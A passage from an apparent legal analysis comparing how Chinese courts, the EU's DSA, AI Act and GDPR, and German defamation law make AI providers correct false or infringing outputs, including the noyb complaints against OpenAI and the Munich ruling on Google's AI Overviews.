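Cheng makes two further points that would narrow many victims' claims. First, he argues that an answer shown to the person it describes generally does not count as published unless other people have seen it or are quite likely to. Li found the false answer himself, so on this view he would have needed evidence about other users, perhaps that Baidu was suggesting the same search to them. Second, he says that text requested as fiction is not a statement of fact. A user who asks for the fake embezzlement story knows it is invented, so that user is normally the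 one liable for posting it as true. The Beijing Internet Court has gone further and held a user liable for publishing an AI-written video script without checking it, according to the court's case report (2026). Cheng argues that the provider shares liability if it knew or should have known that the user was producing defamatory material and did not intervene.

A harmless mistake about someone, such as the wrong job title, is not defamation, but Cheng notes that China's Personal Information Protection Law still lets the person ask the provider to correct it.

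### What courts order providers to do

As Cheng reads Article 995 of the Civil Code, a person whose reputation is being harmed can demand an end to the infringement without proving fault. A careful provider might therefore owe no damages but still have to prevent the output from recurring.

The clearest example of such an order comes from copyright law. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose image generator drew Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users typed his name. The court considered whether the website was at fault only when setting damages, not when finding infringement. It awarded 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 the rights holder sought, partly because the website had tried to limit further infringement.

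The court also ordered the website to use measures such as keyword filters to stop the generator from producing images substantially similar to Ultraman. This stay-down duty covers more than the pictures in the complaint. A filter for the name "Ultraman" is easy to build, but it would miss prompts that describe the character without naming him.

The rights holder also wanted the Ultraman images removed from the training data. The court refused because the website used another company's model through an API and had not trained it, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024). The ruling partly fills a gap in Article 14, which does not divide the work of correction between a developer and the firms that use its model. The website had to filter, since that was what it could do. The developer did not have to do anything, because the rights holder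 had not sued it and the court left its liability open, so its model could go on producing the same images for other customers.

A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, was closer to deliberate misuse. Users of an AI platform uploaded pictures of the character and trained LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator a particular subject or style. The courts did not treat the images as the platform's own act, since users had supplied the pictures and decided what to generate. Instead, they considered whether the platform was at fault for helping, based on factors including how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how the platform made money, and what it had done to prevent abuse.

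The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled against the platform on these factors on appeal in December 2024. It held that the platform should have known what users were doing and had failed to take effective measures, and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, according to *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The trial court had refused the rights holder's request that all Ultraman material on the platform be deleted, because some users might be studying the images privately or have a licence to use them. Baidu appears to have blocked Li's name without making a similar allowance for lawful uses.

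In November 2025 a district court in Shanghai cleared a platform and held the user liable for infringement in a similar dispute over Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. The platform had set up a complaint mechanism and included copyright rules in its user agreement, and the court saw no evidence of fault. Another platform avoided liability after its AI search displayed links to pirated television, partly because it had acted promptly, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement*.

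Complaint systems thus seem to help most when the unlawful material comes from users or other websites. Baidu had complaint channels, and Li had used several of them, but Baidu was still liable for an answer its own system had composed. It is less clear how well such a system has to work. Li, Wang and colleagues described the Shanghai case before the court had published its judgment, and they do not mention whether the rights holder had complained to the platform before suing, or how quickly the platform responded.

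## EU notice and action, and corrective powers in the AI Act

Chinese courts have been more lenient towards platforms whose users supplied the unlawful material than towards Baidu, whose own system composed it. EU legislation makes a similar distinction. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out a detailed complaint procedure for content that users supply, but it is unclear how much of it applies to an answer a chatbot composes. The DSA also requires very large services to manage the risks they create, which can affect how they design a model. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models directly.

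### From notice to appeal

The complaint procedure, notice and action, applies to hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. Suppose someone posts the fake embezzlement story on a social network. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the network to offer an easy electronic way for anyone to report the post. The reporting form should ask for the reasons the post is illegal, its exact location (such as a web address), the complainant's name and email address, and a statement that the complainant believes the notice is accurate. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and national laws, so whether the story counts as defamation depends on the country.

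Under Article 6 of the DSA, the network loses its safe harbour if it knows that the post is illegal and does not remove it "expeditiously". Knowing in general that people post defamation is not enough. A notice about a particular post counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

That condition is hard to meet for defamation. A moderator can see that an image of child abuse is illegal, but cannot tell from a story about stolen road funds whether the theft took place. An audit or a court record would strengthen the official's notice. If he offers only his own denial, the network can plausibly argue that it never knew the story was illegal, and leave it up without losing its protection.

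Unlike American copyright law, EU law requires hosts to handle notices. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell the complainant the outcome and how to challenge it. The DSA sets no deadline in hours or days.

If the network removes the post, Article 17 entitles the user who posted it to a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the network relied on, the law or contract term it applied, and any use of automated tools in the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge, and the network cannot leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. The official can complain in the same way if the network refuses to remove the post.

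Either of them can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The decision does not bind the network, but the network must pay the body's fees if it loses. A complainant who loses owes the network nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Small companies are exempt from these complaint and dispute rules, though they still have to accept notices and give reasons.

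The European procedure protects lawful speech considerably better than the Chinese one, because users of Chinese AI services can appeal only to the company. It also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. This partly addresses Henderson and colleagues' concern that people abuse takedown systems to suppress true statements.

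The procedure does little to stop the story from coming back. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity. Once the network has deleted the post, it doesn't have to search for copies, and the official may have to report each one. Courts and authorities can order monitoring in a specific case, so any duty to keep deleted content from reappearing has to come from such an order. In China, by contrast, an AI provider has to review inputs and outputs from the start.

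Under Article 7, a host that voluntarily looks for illegal content keeps its protection if it does so carefully and in good faith. Hosts still have little incentive to look, because whatever they find counts as knowledge, and they then have to act.

### Risk duties for very large services

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and 28 services now have this status, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

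Article 34 requires these services to assess each year the systemic risks they create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. A company might redesign a feature, handle notices faster, or test and adapt its "algorithmic systems", a term broad enough to include a language model. The Commission could therefore find that a company had done too little to correct its model, although the company normally chooses the measures.

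These duties address patterns, which are hard to correct through individual notices. A chatbot's tendency to invent crimes for people who rarely appear in its training data might be a systemic risk, though one false story about one official hardly would be. Filtering out the official's name would not fix that tendency. But even if the company reduced it, Article 35 would not entitle the official to have any particular answer removed.

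In one recent use of these powers, the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "rabbit hole" effect of its video recommendation system, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The finding concerns how the algorithm behaves, regardless of whether any single video is legal.

The second case is closer to a duty to correct. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for failing to learn from experience, since the risk had stayed largely the same through four annual reports. The suggested remedies include better reporting tools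 and measures to detect scams before anyone complains.

The Commission opened the Meta proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach findings, which Meta can still contest. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover.

### One false statement in three places

The DSA works best for a post on a social network. If the embezzlement story appears there, the official sends the network the post's web address, and the network has to decide whether to remove it. The user who posted it may be liable under national law. The developer whose chatbot wrote the story has no duty under the DSA here. The network has no duty to tell the developer about the story, so the developer may never learn that its model produced it.

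On X, users can ask the chatbot Grok questions, and its replies can appear publicly. If the accusation appears in one of these public replies, the reply has a web address, so the official can report it like any other post. But X would have more trouble claiming protection from liability, because no user wrote the accusation.

AI summaries in search engines are a harder case. Suppose a search for the official's name produces a summary stating that he stole public money. If the summary repeats a false article, the official can send a notice to the article's host. But the article might be accurate and about another man with the same name, as happened to the lawyer Li Xiaoliang on Baidu. The host then has nothing to remove, and only the search company can correct the summary.

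It is unclear whether the search company must process a notice about the summary, because Article 16 applies to hosts and the DSA does not specify whether a search engine is one. Its protection from liability is also doubtful. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that EU courts have long asked whether an intermediary's role was "neutral" or "active", in cases such as *Google France* and *L'Oréal v eBay*. A company whose system writes a new paragraph will struggle to show that its role was neutral.

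The search company must consider the feature in its risk assessment if its search engine is very large. Vermeulen and Lemoine, digital policy specialists at the law firm and consultancy AWO, think Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine, could count either as part of Bing, and so fall under all of Bing's duties, or as a "related system", and so fall under only the risk duties. Neither reading clearly gives a person the right to have an error about them corrected.

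The DSA's protection is weakest for private chats. If a user asks ChatGPT about the official and receives the accusation, the official has no web address to report and may not know the conversation took place. Even if OpenAI counts as a host because it stores the chat, it does not publish the chat, so the rules on complaints and independent dispute bodies for online platforms do not apply. OpenAI has no clear duty under the DSA to delete the answer or stop ChatGPT from repeating it to someone else. The official would have to rely on defamation or data protection law.

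If the user turns the chat into a public page, the official can report its address through notice and action. The DSA is less likely to apply to a chatbot inside a private messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat's My AI, which users can reach only through Snapchat's messages. Because the DSA treats private messaging as communication between people, they conclude that its platform duties would not cover My AI, even though one party to the conversation is a machine.

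### Host, search engine or neither

Much of this uncertainty comes from a dispute over what kind of service a generative AI system is. If it is a host, it must process notices and may be protected from liability. If it is a search engine with enough users, it must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it is unclear whether it is protected from liability. If it is neither, the DSA does not apply to it as a standalone service.

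The argument for calling an AI service a host starts from the fact that it stores prompts supplied by users. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that a broader reading of the law could treat the output as "provided" by the user too, since the user's request prompted it. This is more convincing for deliberate misuse than for falsehoods the model produces on its own. A user who asks for a story in which a named official embezzles money supplies the accusation, but a user who only asks who the official is does not. The same company could therefore resemble a host in some conversations and an author in others.

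Others start from the definition of a search engine, which covers services that search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format". In *Is it a Platform?*, Botero Arcila (2023) argued that some language models could already fit this definition. She thinks Europe should first respond to these systems with existing content moderation law, because many of the risks concern the spread of information. The AI Act's preamble supports part of her case because it mentions chatbots that search the web and combine the results into one answer.

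Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform because it searches the web and also lets users build and share customised versions. They argue that even a model without web access belongs in the search category, because its training compresses much of the internet into its parameters and people use it to find information. This stretches the definition, since a model without web access does not search websites, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, and the DSA counts a search engine's users by their exposure to "indexed" information.

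Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that search engines are hosts. The DSA recognises only three kinds of intermediary: services that transmit information, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosts. A search engine stores queries to personalise its results, so they class it as a host. If they are right, OpenAI would have to accept notices about ChatGPT's answers. But storing a user's question is a poor reason to protect OpenAI from liability for the answer.

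*Beyond Intermediaries* (Bassini and Palumbo, Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains why the Digital Services Act's categories may not fit a generative service. Intermediaries received special protection because they had no editorial control over what others published. If generating a chatbot's answer counts as creating content, the company is a content provider rather than an intermediary.

The paper nevertheless proposes applying the DSA, or rules modelled on it, as a bargain in which AI companies would take on notice procedures and risk duties in return for a host's protection from liability. It argues that small companies would benefit particularly, and it aims to avoid strict liability for text whose production nobody can fully explain. But lawmakers could also avoid strict liability by choosing a fault-based rule like China's. The bargain could also leave the first victims of an error without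 compensation, even where careless design caused it.

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) proposed extending notice and action to developers. Legislation could impose this duty explicitly, so courts would not have to interpret "host" broadly enough to include developers. It would still have to change the procedure, for example by allowing notices to identify content by prompt and answer instead of web address, and specify how many rewordings of the accusation the developer must prevent.

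### The Commission's decisions on ChatGPT and Grok

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly EU users for the six months to March, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so these duties were not yet binding in early December 2026.

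The designation may cover only part of what ChatGPT does. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, a request to list the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The scope remained uncertain because the Commission had not yet published the full decision. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the strongest duties miss the risks of the chatbot itself.

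For the official, this could mean that OpenAI has to manage the risk of false accusations when ChatGPT searches the web but not when it answers from memory. That would be odd, because users often cannot tell whether ChatGPT searched, and the damage is the same either way. The Commission could avoid this result by interpreting its own decision broadly.

The DSA's liability protection depends on who provided a particular piece of information, so even a designated platform has none for text it composes itself. The Next Web argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have protected OpenAI from liability by implying that its output is other people's content. This argument has some force, but designation alone would not determine whether the protection applies.

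Grok came under the DSA by a different route, as part of X's social network. On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X after users had made sexual images of real people with Grok. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching features with a critical impact on those risks.

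The investigation concerns X as a platform. Bassini and Palumbo point out that the Commission may be able to act against a platform that integrates a generative system but not against the system on its own. The risk duties could therefore apply to a model when people use it on X but not when they use it in a separate app.

The risk duties depend heavily on honest self-assessment, as X's reports illustrate. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its assessments and safeguards.

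The investigation was still open on December 3, 2026, more than ten months after it began. A separate case against X suggests that a decision might not end the matter. The Commission fined X 120 million euros in late 2025, partly because it considered the platform's blue checkmarks deceptive. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

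### What the AI Act can require

The dispute over hosts and search engines does not arise under the AI Act, because the Act regulates AI systems and models directly. Three of its articles deal with correction. Article 20 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Articles 55 and 93 cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Article 55 applies only to the most capable of these, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

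| | Article 20 | Article 55 | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The provider of a high-risk system | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Commission, which can make requests to the developer |
| What triggers it | Reason to think the system does not meet the Act's requirements | A serious incident | A breach of the developer's duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk after an evaluation |
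| What must or can follow | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use it | The developer must document the incident and report it, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office | The Commission can ask the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
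| By when | Immediately | Without undue delay | No fixed period |

Article 20 resembles a product recall and is the most direct correction duty in EU AI law. It applies to high-risk systems, so it could cover a recruitment system that invents criminal records for applicants, if the errors show that the system fails the Act's accuracy requirements. It would not cover the embezzlement story, because a chatbot that answers general questions is not high-risk. The duty was to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

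Article 55 mainly requires developers to report serious incidents. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A false accusation might count as a breach of those rules, since EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but it is doubtful whether one wrong answer would be enough. As under Article 14 of China's Interim Measures, the developer reports to the authorities and does not have to tell the victim. Article 55 also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a developer could not report a dangerous fault and then do nothing about it.

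Article 93 gives the Commission a power that Hilbert found missing from the public institutes that evaluate AI models. Before the Commission uses it, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A recall would be a drastic response to false statements about individuals, because it would take the model away from every user. Restrictions or a commitment to improve the model seem more realistic.

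The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and it began by questioning companies about their security procedures. The Next Web reports that the Commission's expert group has singled out nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticised this focus for neglecting fundamental rights. The Commission might take notice of a campaign that used a model to spread thousands of false stories before an election, but probably not of a single official's complaint.

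Rules for models also cover only part of a chatbot. Bassini and Palumbo note that the interface, its warnings and its output filters also influence the harm, and that a company may need to restrict deepfakes in both the model and the finished service. They think the DSA could fill this gap, though the narrow reading of ChatGPT's designation would leave it partly open.

People who believe a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no right to have a false statement about themselves corrected.

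## Rectification and erasure under data protection law

If ChatGPT accuses the official of embezzlement in a private chat, he has no web address to report under the Digital Services Act. He can instead use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been the European Union's main data protection law since 2018 and also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person, published or not. Its duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. For ChatGPT that is OpenAI, which trains the model and runs the service.

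Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. A controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained. Article 16 gives the official a right to have false data about him rectified. Article 17 lets him demand erasure on certain grounds, for example that the company used the data unlawfully. The exceptions to this right include freedom of expression.

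Under Article 19, a controller that rectifies or erases data must notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data of the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For a chatbot, this could mean telling users that the accusation they read was false. Neither Article 14 of China's Interim Measures nor the DSA requires this. But OpenAI would have to search its users' conversations to find them, and it could plausibly call that effort disproportionate.

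A company normally has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. A company that violates the accuracy principle or these rights can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain free of charge to a national data protection authority, which can order the company to correct or erase the data.

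### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The Vienna campaign group noyb has tested these rights in two complaints against OpenAI. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the first, in April 2024, was about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as the group's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date, arguing that it had no way to correct it. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

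OpenAI also did not disclose what data it held about Schrems or where the data came from, although Article 15 gives people a right to know. This makes correction harder. If the date came from a faulty web page, someone could correct the page. That would not be possible if the model generated the date without a source.

The second, far more serious complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) pointed out that the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and that the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply when he complained to the company.

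noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer, fine-tune the model so that it produced accurate results about Holmen, and notify everyone who had received the false story. It also wanted OpenAI to restrict its use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. These demands resemble the steps in China's Article 14, with a notice to readers in place of a report to the state.

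By then OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searched the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. But the original conversation was still available at its permanent link.

### Whether blocking an answer is enough

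noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that a block hides false data without correcting it. The GDPR applies to data that a company keeps internally as well as to data it shares, so on this view OpenAI stays in breach for as long as the false information remains in its system. noyb also rejects OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, because a company cannot escape a duty of accuracy by announcing that it does not meet it. The Hangzhou court was more lenient in the case of the invented campus, where a similar warning counted in the company's favour.

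Even a perfect block would be a poor form of rectification. For Schrems, it would have had the same drawback as Baidu's apparent block on the lawyer Li Xiaoliang's name. A block would have suited Holmen better, because he was not a public figure and few people had reason to ask a chatbot about him.

noyb's point about internal data is harder to assess, because it assumes that the system contains a false record. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, note that hallucinations are not copies of incorrect training data. OpenAI could therefore search its whole training set for the story about Holmen and find nothing to delete.

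This weakens noyb's suggestion that only retraining the entire model could give Holmen certainty. Retraining would help if the false story had entered the training data, which noyb considers possible because ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default. But if the model generated the story from scattered associations, a new model trained on the same kind of data could generate another false story. Removing the true information about Holmen might even leave more gaps for the model to fill with false details. Fine-tuning, which noyb requested in the formal complaint, fits this problem better.

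It is also unclear whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen think this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The answer Holmen received read like a news report, so it should count as personal data. The fake embezzlement story is a less clear case while it remains in the chat of the user who requested it as fiction, but it would look factual to anyone who saw it posted online.

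Christakis argues in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* for regulating what AI systems output rather than their inner workings. Under that approach, web search would be an acceptable correction if it reliably produced the right answer. But the correction would not apply where the same model runs without web search, for instance in another company's app.

### Whether a model contains personal data

European regulators disagree about whether the GDPR's rights apply to the model itself. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) makes the clearest case that they do not. It begins by explaining that software splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of parameters that reflect how these fragments relate to one another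 in different contexts. The finished model contains these parameters but not the original sentences, and it has no entry for Mia Müller.

EU judges have treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they can be used to identify a particular person. The Hamburg authority thinks a word fragment such as "ller", or its statistical link to "Mü", cannot be used that way. The Danish authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

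Researchers have nevertheless got some models to reproduce personal details from their training data. The Hamburg authority replies that these attacks may be illegal in Germany and take disproportionate effort. Under EU case law, only lawful and reasonably practical ways of identifying someone count. One research team reported an attack that cost $200. According to the authority, that figure covered the queries but not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of training data.

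The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked for its view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* treats whether a model is anonymous as a question of fact to be decided for each model. Information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in parameters. A model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in its training set is insignificant, whether by direct extraction or through queries, including by accident. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice can never pass this test.

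The EDPB's position seems stronger for well-known people. If a chatbot without web access gives a politician's correct birthday to anyone who asks, it doesn't matter how difficult a sophisticated attack would be. The EDPB also recognises that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, which helps people in Holmen's position. But its test concerns people whose data went into training, and a model could also generate a false claim that someone committed a crime when it had no data about them.

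Neither document settles the law. Hamburg offered its paper as a contribution to debate, and the EDPB's opinion guides national authorities but leaves them to decide each case. The two views have different consequences for correction.

| | Hamburg's view | EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can have corrected or erased | The chatbot's input and output, but nothing in the model | Input and output, and in principle personal data in the model if it is not anonymous |
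| What follows if the developer trained the model unlawfully | The developer is responsible for the breach, but it and others may lawfully use the model | An authority can order corrective measures, which may affect later use |
| Whether an authority can order the model's deletion | Unlawful training gives no reason to stop using the model | Yes, if lesser measures are not possible and deletion is proportionate |
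| What a company using another developer's model must do | Handle requests about input and output, and use safeguards against data extraction | Also check, as far as the risk requires, that the developer trained the model lawfully |

In Hamburg's view, a company that reliably corrected its chatbot's answers would have done enough, even if it left the underlying model unchanged. The EDPB thinks an authority might require more. The authority could order the company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset, or the whole dataset and the model if that was the only proportionate solution. It should consider whether retraining would be enough, and take account of the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and the cost.

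Those orders are meant for a developer that had no legal basis for using the training data. A false answer breaks a different rule, and the opinion does not explain what Article 16 requires when a model generates one. It mentions letting people report data that a model has memorised so that the developer can try machine unlearning, which aims to make the model behave as if it had never learned the data. But it presents both this and output filters as optional safeguards, so it gives Holmen no clear right to either. An authority also seems unlikely to find it proportionate to delete a model used by hundreds of millions of people because it gets one person's birthday wrong.

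The opinion adds that, under Article 19, a developer that erases or rectifies personal data may have to notify the companies that deploy its model. This could matter when several companies share a model, because a small firm that rents it may not otherwise learn that the developer has found a fault.

### No decision on accuracy so far

No authority has yet ruled on either noyb complaint. Under the GDPR, cross-border cases are generally led by the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which for OpenAI is Ireland. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office did mostly sales work and had no real control over the model. The case went to the Irish Data Protection Commission anyway, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing. The birthday complaint moved from Austria to Ireland and was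 pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how the regulator advised technology companies between 2021 and 2025 on AI products before their launch. The document's observations have separate chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification.

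Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had acted sooner, temporarily restricting ChatGPT in March 2023, partly over inaccurate information. In November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month public information campaign. By then the case no longer concerned accuracy. The breaches listed by the law firm ADVANT Nctm concern the legal basis for training, privacy information, age checks, failure to report a data breach, and non-compliance with an earlier order to run a campaign.

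The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, after considering only the first of the company's ten grounds of appeal. According to the news site PPC Land, the court's full reasons, published in May, show that it found Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI and did not decide whether the company had broken the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the Garante's decision the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe, so the annulment left no precedent even on the issues the court did not decide.

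In May 2026, Canadian officials found that OpenAI had not given people adequate means to correct or remove their information, as Gülen (2026) reports in *Canada finds OpenAI violated national privacy laws*.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon change the GDPR. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, would let companies use personal data to train and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest". This legal ground requires no consent, but the company's interest must outweigh the person's. Many developers already rely on it, though its use for training is disputed. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data without names might not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the people behind it.

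EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data but accepted the Commission's idea on AI. A new article would expressly allow developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). noyb called this "digital expropriation".

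If this becomes law, the official will find it harder to argue that OpenAI trained on his data unlawfully, and so harder to demand erasure on that ground. His right to accurate data would not change, because permission to use someone's data does not make a false statement about them true. The member states also kept the old definition, which leaves the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB unresolved. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the member states.

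## German defamation rulings that forbid repetition

The GDPR protects people but not companies, while German civil law protects the reputations of both. In January 2026, AI-written summaries in Google's search engine linked two Munich publishers to fraud. The publishers sued under German civil law and won an order forbidding Google to repeat the claims. To comply, Google must keep the claims from reappearing, whereas Article 14 of China's Interim Measures does not require a correction to succeed.

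### How an order to desist works

If a false statement unlawfully damages someone's reputation, that person can ask a German court for an order to desist (*Unterlassung*). The claimant has to show a risk that the statement will appear again, but does not have to show that the defendant was careless. Cheng reads Article 995 of China's Civil Code in much the same way. Damages generally do require fault.

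One violation is normally enough to establish the risk of repetition. The defendant can remove that risk by signing a declaration promising to stop and to pay a penalty if it violates that promise. Deleting the statement is usually not enough. These disputes therefore tend to begin with a lawyer's letter demanding such a declaration, and go to court if the recipient refuses.

A defendant that breaches an order faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time, or detention of its managers. The maximum is small for a company like Google, but a search engine can show the same falsehood to many people in an afternoon. Fault can matter again at this stage. In a chatbot case, for example, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm threatened fines only for culpable breaches. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution might therefore avoid a fine even if the falsehood came back, though none of the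 rulings settles how much precaution is enough.

### Direct and indirect liability

Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes between those who cause a violation themselves and those who contribute to someone else's. A newspaper is directly liable for what it prints, while a search engine that links to a defamatory page has traditionally been only indirectly liable. This gives the search engine protection similar to a host's under EU law. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act only after it receives specific notice of an obvious violation. The judges reasoned that people could not use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the people who write the pages it finds.

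Autocomplete, which suggests search terms, falls somewhere in between. In 2013 the same court held Google responsible for the suggestions as its own content, but generally required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation. So a company does not always have to prevent a statement in advance, even when the statement is its own.

### What Google's summaries claimed

The Munich case began with a Google search on January 20, 2026, according to LG München I (2026). The search combined the name of Verlagshaus24, a publishing house's online shop, with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. Above the ordinary results, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary written by its AI, which began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the summary, the shop lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people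 who had already paid, ignored letters and kept changing its name to avoid being traced. The summary advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consult a lawyer.

A search on January 26 produced a different summary, which described unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers could not remember. Both summaries cited a law firm's warning about another business. The warning did not mention the publishing house or its subsidiary, the second claimant.

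On February 2, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email, demanding a declaration with a penalty. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to its online form, where they resubmitted the complaint. On February 10, a search still produced a summary with similar main points. Google asked for more information on February 24.

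The summaries changed before the court hearing on April 23, and the new ones warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This was a better correction than Baidu's apparent block on Li Xiaoliang's name, because anyone who repeated the search would now learn the truth. But it did not reach people who had read the January versions and never searched again.

On May 28 the court issued a preliminary injunction, a provisional order from a faster procedure than a full trial.

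### Whose statement it was

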